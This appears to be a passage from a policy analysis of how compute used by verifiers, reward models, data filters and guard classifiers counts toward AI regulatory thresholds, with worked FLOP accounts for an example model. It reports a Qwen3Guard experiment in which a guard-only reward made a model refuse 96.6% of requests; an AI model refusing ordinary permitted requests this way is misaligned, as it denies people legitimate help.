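R1-Zero's GPU-hours are little help in estimating the compute used by verifier models, because its rewards came only from rules. *DeepTrans* (2025), a smaller project, trained a translation model on eight of its 16 chips and ran DeepSeek-V3 as the judge on the other eight. Reinforcement learning took about 2,000 GPU-hours, so the judge accounted for about 1,000.

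*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports four runs in which two H100s trained a model with 4 billion parameters and a third H100 ran a frozen model of the same size to score its work. That is one scoring chip for every two training chips, the same ratio as in the example. A fifth run, with smaller models, used one chip for training and one for scoring. Each run took only 8 to 18 GPU-hours. The number of chips is a rough guide to FLOP.

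### How large reinforcement learning has become

The verifier's share of total compute depends on the size of the training stage it serves. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. By 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training compute would have grown from 3.6% of pretraining compute, the figure for R1-Zero, to more than 100% in less than a year. Growth that fast cannot last once reasoning training uses a large part of a developer's chips, so the trend is weak evidence about 2026.

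The example model's 18% is well above R1's share and well below a majority. With the same verifier settings, the verifier's running compute is always half of the policy's:

| Reinforcement learning as a share of the main model's compute | Verifier's running compute as a share of the same total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% |
| 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% |

Current recipes make the share harder to define. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* describes a pattern that spread in 2026, in which a developer trains several specialist models, each with reinforcement learning in one field, and then trains a single student to match them. The student generates a rollout, the relevant specialist computes the probability it would have given each token, and the student is trained to bring its own probabilities closer to the specialist's. DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra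 both used more than ten specialists. Microsoft combined three specialists into MAI-Thinking-1 by fine-tuning on their written reasoning.

A specialist that scores a student this way only runs a forward pass, so if it is the same size as the student, it uses 2N FLOP per token, a quarter of the student's own compute. Training the specialists with reinforcement learning takes much more compute, and whether that compute counts could depend on how the developer combines them. The K2 Team merged its specialists' weights, and the European Commission counts the compute used to train weights that are later combined. A developer that distils its specialists into a student can cite the exemption for training parent models. If the example's developer moved all its reasoning training into specialists and then distilled them, up to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP could be left out of the EU total, although the work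 would be much the same.

Developers of frontier models do not publish enough to fill in the formula. Epoch AI's figures for o1 are guesses, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its "universal verifier". Even the paper for DeepSeekMath-V2, an open model, omits the GPU-hours, the number of rollouts and the length of the analyses. Outsiders can often find V and N for open models but must guess k and r.

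### When one model solves and judges

The EU exempts the training of an auxiliary model even if it coincides with the main model's training. This exemption is hard to apply when the same network both solves problems and judges solutions, as often happens in reasoning training.

DeepSeekMath-V2 does this in alternating stages. In every round, Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier and then started the proof generator from the verifier's weights. The verifier training from at least the last round therefore carried over into the finished model, which both writes and checks proofs.

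Kimi K2 combines the roles more closely. The same model writes answers and ranks them, and during training the developers keep updating the judge with results from tasks that a program can check. In *SAGE* (2026), one network sets problems, plans, solves and criticises, and a single update trains all four roles together. An external checker decides whether answers are correct, and the critic's training is optional and covers only the format of its output. Little of the compute in SAGE therefore belongs to the judge alone.

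On a literal reading, the exemption covers judge training in all these cases. For the example model, the choice of reading decides whether it crosses the threshold:

- Main model plus the verifier's running compute: 9.1 × 10^24 + 8 × 10^23 = 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP
- The same with the verifier's training: 9.9 × 10^24 + 1.6 × 10^23 ≈ 1.006 × 10^25 FLOP

The wording supports the literal reading, but that reading fits poorly with the annex's definition of training compute for ordinary models, which is based on parameter updates. When the judge shares the main model's weights, training the judge updates the main model's parameters.

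Judge training can also make the model better at its main task. Shao and colleagues found that a generator without this training tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The finished model could correct itself, and its proofs for difficult competition problems improved substantially with more rounds of revision, up to eight attempts. Judge training with this effect belongs among the activities intended to enhance capabilities, which the Act's recital covers.

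The literal reading would also be easy to exploit. A DeepSeekMath-V2 rollout contains a proof and a self-analysis, and the self-analysis has a weight of 0.24 in the reward. A provider could claim that 24% of the reinforcement learning compute trained a judge and leave that share out of its total. Another could split the compute in proportion to the number of tokens in each part and get a different figure for the same run.

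The Commission's phrase still has a purpose under a narrower reading. It could cover a copy of the main model that a developer trains only to judge and then discards. The copy starts identical to the main model, but none of its later updates reach the released weights, so the exemption can apply to the copy's training without removing any of the main model's own training from the count. Nothing in the annex confirms this reading, and a provider that relies on it should document it as an assumption.

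| Arrangement | Does judge training change the released weights? | Judge's training under the narrower reading |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model, as in *DeepTrans* | No | Left out |
| Copy of the main model, trained to judge and then discarded | No | Left out |
| Judge first, then solver from the same weights, as in *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Yes | Counted |
| One network updated in both roles, as in Kimi K2 | Yes | Counted |

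If a judge shares weights with the final model, training the judge also counts under Erben and colleagues' test, the upstream rule and California's definition, because this reinforcement learning updates that model.

The compute used to run the judge probably counts in all four arrangements, so a developer with a shared network should log three kinds of tokens: those it generates when solving, those it reads and writes when judging, and those it trains on to improve its judging. The self-analysis at the end of a DeepSeekMath-V2 rollout belongs with the solving tokens. The generator writes it as part of the rollout and is trained on it in the same update, so the policy's 8N already covers it, and adding it under judging would count it twice.

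## Safety classifiers

A safety classifier usually adds less than 1% to the example model's training compute, wherever the developer uses it. Estimates become much larger if they include the language model that the classifier started from, or treat the compute for screening users' traffic as training. The same classifier can work at any of three stages, and the stage largely decides whether its compute counts:

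- Before pretraining, it can remove dangerous documents. Running it probably doesn't count under the EU's rules, because the aim is to take a capability away.
- During reinforcement learning, it can supply part of the reward. Running it then probably counts, because its verdicts affect how the main model's weights change.
- After release, it can screen prompts and outputs as a guard model. This doesn't count under the EU's rules or those of the Frontier Model Forum.

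### Removing dangerous documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give an unusually full account of the compute used by a safety filter. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to biological weapons. Software first searched each document for terms that a large language model had extracted from specialist papers. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this search and needed no further check. The rest went to a small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, which determined whether they were kept.

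| Step | FLOP | Share of the filtering compute |
|---|---|---|
| A 70-billion-parameter model labels documents | 4.5 × 10^19 | 17% |
| A large model generates synthetic examples | 1.3 × 10^20 | 51% |
| The classifier trains on the examples | 6.1 × 10^18 | 2% |
| The classifier checks the documents with listed terms | 7.7 × 10^19 | 29% |
| Total | 2.6 × 10^20 | |

Preparing the examples took more than twice as much compute as checking the corpus. For quality filters, checking the corpus usually takes more, but here the corpus was small and the word search meant the classifier did not have to process most of it.

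O'Brien and colleagues put the filter's total compute at 0.83% of the model's training compute. Their training figure, 3.14 × 10^22 FLOP, includes the work of recomputing intermediate results. The usual formula, 6 × N × D, gives 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for training, which raises the filter's share to 1.2%.

An estimate from chip time is over 60 times the operation count for running the classifier. The filtering run used 80 H100s for about a day and a half, which at 50% utilisation would be 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 16% of the training compute. Some of that time probably went on the word search, which runs on ordinary processors.

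Counting documents can also mislead. ModernBERT-Large has about 400 million parameters, so its share of the pretraining compute implies that it read about 87 billion tokens. That is 17% of the text, although only 8% of the documents reached it, probably because documents with listed terms were longer than average. A developer should therefore log tokens.

The filter lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 35.3% on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. On a version where the model rated each answer without seeing the others, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 25.7%, about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge.

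*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared several classifiers on synthetic documents using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed documents and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used the small model. When they added Sonnet as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data.

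Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Scores on general tests did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues publish no FLOP figure for the filter. They pretrained pairs of models from scratch to measure its effect, which probably took far more compute than the filter.

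Checking in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.4 × 10^8 FLOP per token of the original corpus. At that rate, checking the example model's 50 trillion raw tokens would take roughly 7 × 10^21 FLOP. Preparing the examples would add only 2 × 10^20 FLOP if that step stayed the same size. The total is 0.1% of the example model's pretraining compute. As with quality filtering, having an 8-billion-parameter model read every raw token would take over 100 times as much.

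Other developers build safety filtering into a longer process. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step process that begins with a safety classifier for web data.

### Guard models and the models they start from

Most open guard models are general language models that developers have fine-tuned to recognise harmful content. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists the size and training data of many of them. The last column below assumes 1,000 tokens per example and one pass through the data.

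| Guard model | Year | Parameters | Training examples | Own training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus | 2026 | 14 billion | 200,000 | 1.7 × 10^19 |
| NemotronGuard | 2025 | 8 billion | 514,617 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 1.19 million | Up to 5.7 × 10^19 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 2026 | 0.6 or 8 billion | 2.8 million | Up to 1.3 × 10^20 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 billion | Not published | Unknown |
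| GPTSafeGuard | 2025 | 20 billion | Not published | Unknown |

All the known figures are tiny next to the compute that went into the underlying language models. Suppose the example model's developer fine-tunes a guard with 8 billion parameters on a million examples:

6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^9 ≈ 5 × 10^19 FLOP

If the language model it started from had trained on 15 trillion tokens, the guard's inherited compute is:

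6 × 8 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

The second figure is about 15,000 times the first. The guard is 0.0006% of the example's pretraining compute by the first figure and nearly 10% by the second. If the guard were built on Qwen3-8B, counting its base would add 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP and push the example model's total over the EU threshold, to 1.08 × 10^25, although none of the guard's weights enter the main model. None of the rules now in force appears to require counting the base, so a developer that publishes a figure for a guard should say whether it includes the base.

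Even the compute used to train the guard itself can be hard to determine. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), large Qwen models labelled examples by voting. If a 72-billion-parameter model processed all 1.19 million examples once, it used 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, three times as much as fine-tuning the largest guard. The developers also trained intermediate models to find borderline cases and correct mistaken labels. The smaller version of *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) learned from the larger one, so its development included training and then running a model 13 times its size.

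Small guards can score nearly as well as large ones. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged 88.1 on English tests of harmful prompts, while the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 90.0. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a 0.3-billion-parameter guard that scored within 1.4 points of the best model in its comparison. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) recommends using a small guard for the first check and a larger one for uncertain cases.

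### Serving overhead is not training compute

Developers usually report a guard's compute as overhead, the extra compute for each request as a percentage of what the main model uses to answer it. Anthropic has published such figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, guards trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and prohibited content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports an overhead of 23.7% for classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

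*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared several later designs with that generation, setting its compute overhead at 100. A single classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt had an overhead of 150. Putting a smaller classifier in front, so that only about 10% of traffic reached the larger one, reduced the overhead to 27.8, though newer models and more efficient software contributed to the reduction. The final design's overhead was 3.5. If the original overhead was 23.7%, the final design's was 0.8%, which fits the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

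Most of the final saving came from a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activations as it generates text. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would take about 377,000 FLOP per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a full classifier.

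These percentages apply to serving, so adding them to training compute is a mistake. Increasing the example model's 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP by 23.7% would give 1.13 × 10^25 and wrongly suggest that the model had crossed the EU threshold. The compute used for screening depends on how much people use the model. If the example model processed 100 trillion tokens after release, it would use 10^25 FLOP, and a guard with 23.7% overhead would use another 2.4 × 10^24. Neither amount would change the training total, because the weights were already final.

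The percentage also depends on the size of the main model. An 8-billion-parameter guard that processes every token adds 16% to the compute used to serve the example model, but would double the compute for a main model of its own size.

A classifier that takes little compute to run can still take a lot to train. Training a probe on a million 1,000-token examples would require running the example model on all of them, which takes 10^20 FLOP, twice as much as fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter guard. This compute should probably not count toward the main model's total, because training the probe doesn't change the main model's weights.

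### Should safety work be exempt?

Casper and colleagues would let developers leave activities out of the compute count if their only purpose is to reduce risks to society and they don't also make the model more capable. Examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. Without this exemption, a developer just below a threshold would have a reason to skip a safety measure. Because developers may present ordinary capability work as safety work, Casper and colleagues would require a written justification that auditors can check.

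Erben and colleagues advise regulators against exempting techniques based on their aim. They argue that safety and capability techniques are often hard to tell apart, that safety techniques can make a model more capable, and that such exemptions would make the definition of training compute less coherent.

The worry that counting classifier compute would discourage safety work seems weak when a filter adds only 0.1% to training compute, since a developer is unlikely to drop it for that. It is more serious for an 8-billion-parameter guard that reads the whole corpus, because its 8 × 10^23 FLOP would use up almost all of the example model's margin. The developer might then choose a smaller classifier, though the Anthropic experiment suggests that this would not necessarily make the filter worse.

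The condition about side effects is also hard to check. In *Deep Ignorance*, the model trained with both filtering steps throughout averaged 57.4% on four general tests, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. It scored nearly five points higher on text comprehension and one point lower on general knowledge. These differences may be due to chance, but a strict auditor could treat the higher average as a gain in capability and refuse the exemption to a filter whose only purpose was safety.

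The two proposals usually lead to the same result for filters. Erben and colleagues leave out ordinary filters, whatever their purpose, and their test also excludes a guard that only screens users' traffic.

Guards are more complicated under the proposal from Casper and colleagues, which covers the whole system a developer builds. The safety exemption excludes the 5 × 10^19 FLOP used to fine-tune the guard, but it may not exclude the compute used to pretrain a private general-purpose base model, because the company did not pretrain that model only to reduce risk. If the base model is open, a separate exemption for open resources excludes its pretraining compute.

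### A harm classifier as a training reward

The two proposals conflict when a safety classifier helps train the main model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes one such case, in which the 4-billion-parameter guard model scored answers during reinforcement learning of Qwen3-4B.

The developers tried two rewards. With the guard alone, the model received 1 if both its reasoning and its final answer were safe, and 0 otherwise. The combined reward also used WorldPM, the reward model pretrained on readers' votes, to score helpfulness. An unsafe response could score no higher than −10 and a refusal no higher than −5. Any other response received its helpfulness score. The table gives results for answers without written reasoning, and a different guard model judged safety and refusals.

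| Training reward | Safe responses | Refusals | Win rate on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Guard alone | 100% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Guard and helpfulness | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

There is a good case for exempting the guard-only reward, since its sole aim was safety and the model became less useful. But the model's mathematics score also rose, from 19.1 to 19.5, and an auditor would have to decide whether that was a side effect or noise. Few developers would release such a model anyway, because it refuses almost everything.

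The combined reward is more realistic, but it does not qualify for the exemption, because it was meant to make the model helpful as well as safe, and the win rate went up. A developer also can't exempt the guard's share of the scoring and count only WorldPM's, because the guard also detected refusals, and penalising those pushed the model towards useful answers.

The test from Erben and colleagues avoids these questions. It counts the compute used to run the guard, whichever reward the developer uses, but not the compute used to fine-tune it beforehand, as with any frozen reward model. California's definition also includes reinforcement learning regardless of its purpose. The EU's position on the guard-only reward is less certain, because that reward is not intended to enhance capabilities.

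| Compute | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter: running | Left out if capabilities don't improve | Left out |
| Guard-only reward: scoring | Left out if capabilities don't improve | Counts |
| Combined reward: scoring | Counts | Counts |
| Guard for users' traffic: own training | Left out | Left out |
| Guard for users' traffic: inherited from a private model | Probably counts | Left out |

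In the example model's preference training, scoring the answers with an 8-billion-parameter guard would take 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP, in addition to the main model's 8 × 10^21. Casper and colleagues also exempt training a model to refuse criminal requests, so their exemption could cover both amounts, which together equal about 0.1% of pretraining compute.

If a developer added a safety check to reasoning training and passed off the whole stage as safety work, it would exclude much more compute, 18% of the example model's total. The word "only" in the exemption should prevent that, but auditors would still have to judge every mixture of safety and capability training. Counting a guard's scoring whenever it affects the main model's weights avoids those judgements and adds only 0.7% to the total, even if an 8-billion-parameter guard processes every rollout.

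## Adding up the account for one model and checking it

Including all auxiliary models, the example model's training compute is between 9.1 × 10^24 and 10.1 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on the counting rule. The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls inside that range. The generative verifier accounts for nearly all of the difference.

### The full account

Adding up the account requires a few assumptions about details that the separate calculations left open. The developer downloads the SigLIP 2 So400m encoder and keeps it frozen. Images supply 2 trillion of the 25 trillion pretraining tokens. The reward model and the verifier start as copies of the pretrained main model. The developer finishes training them before reinforcement learning begins and discards them when it ends. The guard for users' traffic starts from an open language model, and the two small filters start from networks trained on 2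 trillion tokens each.

All figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10.

| Component | Own training | Running | Inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model: pretraining | 7.5 | – | – |
| Main model: reasoning training | 1.6 | – | – |
| Image encoder, 400 million parameters | 0.025 | 0.006 | None |
| Data-filtering classifier, 100 million | Under 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Safety filter for training data, 400 million | Under 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
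| Reward model, 50 billion | 0.001 | 0.002 | Already in the main model |
| Generative verifier, 50 billion | 0.16 | 0.80 | Already in the main model |
| Guard for users' traffic, 8 billion | Under 0.001 | None before release | 0.7 |

Each rule selects different cells from this table:

| Rule | Total | Side of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 9.10 | Under |
| Epoch AI, both columns added | 9.13 | Under |
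| Frontier Model Forum | 9.13, or 9.95 if running compute counts | Under |
| California | At least 9.90 | Under (its own threshold is 100) |
| Erben and colleagues | 9.93 | Under |
| European Commission, likely reading | 9.94 | Under |
| Casper and colleagues | 10.08 | Over |
| European Commission, if training the verifier and reward model also counts | 10.10 | Over |

The two rows for the European Commission differ by 0.16, and the verifier's training accounts for almost all of that difference. The lower total applies here because the developer discards the verifier. The higher total would apply, under the narrower reading of the exemption, if the developer released a network that both solves and judges.

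The figure for Casper and colleagues is a minimum, because the account above leaves out versions of the model that the developer trained and abandoned, as well as evaluations. Casper and colleagues would count both because they are part of development, even though the final model does not descend from them.

The first-pass total of 9.94 omits several small items. The encoder's figure covers only the image tower's main training. Including the discarded text tower, the captioning decoder and the self-learning stage adds 0.040. The main model's preference training adds 0.008 and the reference model adds 0.002, which brings the total to 9.99. If the developer trained the 400-million-parameter encoder along with the language model instead of freezing it, the total would be 10.01, and the model would cross the threshold.

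Attention affects the total more than all of these items together. A correction of 6%, as for Llama 3.1 405B, would raise the example's total from 9.94 to about 10.5, and rollouts of 20,000 tokens probably need a larger correction. The main model alone would rise only to about 9.6. Under the likely EU reading, the provider should expect to exceed the threshold and prepare to notify the Commission, even though its first total is below the threshold.

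### Which assumption changes the total most

The developer could easily have an 8-billion-parameter model read the whole raw corpus to filter the data, or build the verifier on a private model that it pretrained separately, with the same size and data as the main model. The table shows these and other changes, one at a time.

| Change to the example | European Commission, likely reading | Casper and colleagues |
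|---|---|---|
| None | 9.94 | 10.08 |
| An 8-billion-parameter model filters the data | 10.73 | 10.87 |
| The verifier has its own private base | 9.94 | 17.58 |
| The verifier has 8 billion parameters and an open base | 9.27 | 9.27 |
| A program checks half of the rollouts | 9.54 | 9.68 |
| The verifier processes the rollout again for each judgement | 11.14 | 11.28 |
| The verifier writes 32 judgements instead of four | 12.74 | 12.88 |

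The separate base has by far the largest effect under one rule and no effect under the other. Under the likely EU reading, the larger data filter matters more, adding 0.79, about as much as running the verifier.

Under the EU reading, the largest change comes from how much text the verifier generates. An outsider who knew the exact size of both models and the length of every rollout could still be wrong by 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

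The published tolerances do not help much here, because both are larger than the 0.06 between the first total and the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's 5% is about 0.5, which covers the encoder, both filters, the reward model and the verifier's training (about 0.2 together) but not running the verifier. Erben and colleagues would let a provider skip detailed tracking below 20%, which is about 2 here, enough for the verifier and the large data filter combined.

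The Commission's 30% margin is even wider. For a reported value of 9.94, it runs from 7.0 to 12.9, and every EU total in the table falls within that range.

### Comparing operations with chip-hours

Chip-hours can reveal work that an operation count has missed. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates and treat a large gap between them as a possible sign of non-compliance. Cloud companies also hold data about the workloads they host. This data could confirm the hours for a verifier running on rented chips, although the researchers say that obtaining it may require new legal powers.

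The comparison works only if each stage has its own utilisation figure. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of text generation. Suppose the example's developer uses H100 chips and reaches 25% in pretraining and 10% in everything connected with reasoning training:

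- Pretraining: 7.5 × 10^24 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 8.4 million chip-hours
- Reasoning training, with the verifier: 2.56 × 10^24 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.10 × 3,600) ≈ 7.2 million chip-hours

The verifier accounts for about 2.7 million of those hours, or 17% of the total, but only about 10% of the operations. Applying 25% utilisation to all 15.6 million hours would give 1.39 × 10^25 FLOP, 38% above the operation count. The gap would look like undeclared compute, but it would come entirely from using the wrong utilisation figure.

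The utilisation range for reinforcement learning is itself uncertain, since the appendix to the same analysis gives 1–10% instead of 5–20%. At 5% utilisation, reasoning training with the verifier would take 14.4 million chip-hours, well above the figure for pretraining. A developer should measure utilisation on its own runs, separately for the chips that serve the verifier.

The number format also affects the count, because chips do more operations per second with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. For H800 chips, Denain and Wu use peak speeds of 1,513 trillion operations per second in 8-bit and 989 trillion in 16-bit. A developer that trains in 16 bits but runs its verifier in 8 bits would underestimate the verifier's compute by about a third if it used the 16-bit speed for both.

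### Shared models and judges bought through an API

The main model, the reward model and the verifier share the same pretraining, so the account includes its compute only once. Denain and Wu likewise count a base model's pretraining only once when a company has also released a fine-tuned version of it. The simplest way to avoid double counting is to record which weights each auxiliary model started from.

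If several main models use one verifier, the developer can use its logs to assign each model the compute spent running the verifier for it, but it needs a rule for assigning the verifier's training compute. If three models shared the example's verifier, dividing its training compute equally would lower the total under the rule of Casper and colleagues from 10.08 × 10^24 to 9.97 × 10^24 FLOP, so a bookkeeping decision would put the model below 10^25. Assigning the full amount to each model, as with a shared data filter, avoids this reduction. Whichever rule the developer chooses, it should write it down before it knows the total.

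When the developer rents a judge through an API, its compute is harder to measure because the seller does not usually disclose the model's parameter count. Casper and colleagues would still count this compute, since the developer paid for it, and would accept a reasonable estimate based on what is known about the model and the market price of compute.

One way to estimate a rented judge's compute is to take the token count, which the invoice normally lists, and guess the model's size. If a rented judge did all the verifier's work in the example, it would process 8 trillion tokens. With 20 to 100 billion active parameters, that would take between 3.2 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

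The other estimate starts from the bill. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars by way of chip-hours, at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and the same formula works in reverse:

FLOP = (bill ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

A hypothetical bill of $2 million, with utilisation of 5–20%, implies between 1.2 × 10^23 and 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This range is wider than the first, and it is probably too high because the bill includes the seller's profit and other costs. But if both ranges describe the same job, the developer can narrow its estimate to their overlap, 3.2 × 10^23 to 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

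Outsourcing the judging might make its compute hard to establish, but the bill is exact, easy to audit and would still appear in the accounts. That is one reason Casper and colleagues want regulators to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the requirements.

### Publishing the account line by line

A single total hides all these decisions. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that auditors can check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption, much as companies explain the estimated value of assets in their financial accounts. For auxiliary models, such a report could contain lines like these:

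| Item | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP per parameter per token | FLOP | EU treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier: grading rollouts | 50 billion | 4 trillion read, 4 trillion written | 2 | 8 × 10^23 | Counted |
| Verifier: own training | 50 billion | 0.4 trillion written and trained on | 8 | 1.6 × 10^23 | Left out as auxiliary training |
| Reward model: scoring answers | 50 billion | 20 billion read | 2 | 2 × 10^21 | Counted |
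| Data filter: scoring documents | 100 million | 50 trillion read | 2 | 10^22 | Counted |

Anyone can multiply across a row to check it. A regulator that disagreed with the treatment in the last column could recalculate the total without asking the developer for more data. The developer should also name each model's starting weights in the report and say whether it measured or estimated the token counts.

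Most of the raw data for these lines could come from a log kept for other purposes. Dean and Larsen want companies to record every workload with its type, chips, chip-hours, model and data, and their sample log includes a classifier that detects misuse. The public disclosure would be much coarser. Their example lists safeguard classifiers separately, at 4% of a company's compute, and capabilities research at 64%. A verifier would presumably be counted in the 64%, so a model's account has to come from the underlying log.

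A company that considers its verifier a trade secret may reasonably decline to publish its full account. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Evaluators with such access could check each line of an account while the company published only the totals for each kind of auxiliary model.

### What research spending can and cannot reveal

Outside figures on AI companies' compute might seem to offer a check on the example's proportions. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models:

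| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs, mostly from Epoch AI's database. The final runs' share of MiniMax's spending depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost they could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model and the rest of its family, the share falls to about 12%.

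The other 77–90% of the money also paid for experiments, basic research and models that the companies never released, so it does not measure what auxiliary models used. It covered synthetic data too, which is closer to auxiliary compute, but the figures do not separate it out. Verifiers could fall on either side of the division, because the final-run figures include post-training but Epoch AI's method notes have no rule for models that score answers.

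With four judgements per rollout, the helpers in the example, including the training of the verifier, add about 11% to the main model's FLOP. If every FLOP cost the same, that would be 1–3% of the spending outside the final runs at companies whose final runs take up a share of spending like OpenAI's or MiniMax's. With 32 judgements per rollout, it would be 4–12%. Either amount fits easily within that spending, so the spending data cannot show whether a company uses four judgements per rollout or 32.

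Spending is also an imperfect guide to FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Research therefore accounts for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

The shares do matter under Casper and colleagues' rule, because a company that counted every experiment and abandoned version belonging to a project could reach a total several times the compute of the final run. The EU's exemption for research that helps only through what people learn from it would remove much of that extra compute. For a developer with shares like these, how experiments are counted could affect the total far more than how reward models are counted.

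### Anthropic's figure for its own models

Frontier developers rarely indicate how much compute they use, but in December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, attributes the disclosure to Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish.

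According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. None of these accounts specifies whether it also includes the compute for running verifiers, generating synthetic data or filtering documents. This uncertainty hardly matters for a model that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but a model at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP with helpers in the same proportion as the example's would pass 10^26 once they were counted.

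One commenter on the forum post had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit format. After the announcement, the commenter thought it more likely that Anthropic had trained smaller models in 16-bit format, with lower utilisation. If the Opus 4 models are among those below 10^26, the original guess was at least three times too high. With errors that large, outside estimates can't reveal an auxiliary share of 10%.

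According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress that the FLOP count of a single training run is now a poor measure of capability. Compute remains essential, but much of it goes to experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Kaplan, like Epoch AI, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1. The two had almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o 127 on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

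Kaplan's argument also complicates a check suggested by Erben and colleagues, which is to investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The developer of such a model might have left a large verifier out of the count, but it might equally have better algorithms, as Anthropic believes it does. The check can identify an account worth auditing, but explaining the result requires the itemised lines.

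The announcement could make counting rules more important in the United States. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish said Anthropic had been recommending since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers be lowered from 10^26 to 10^25. He expects the lower threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

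If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 FLOP and kept its present definition, it would also be unclear whether the example model exceeded California's threshold, because the definition doesn't specify which auxiliary compute to count. The model's total would be 9.90 × 10^24 FLOP with only the scoring of answers included, and about 10.1 × 10^24 FLOP with the encoder, the filters and the training of the verifier added.
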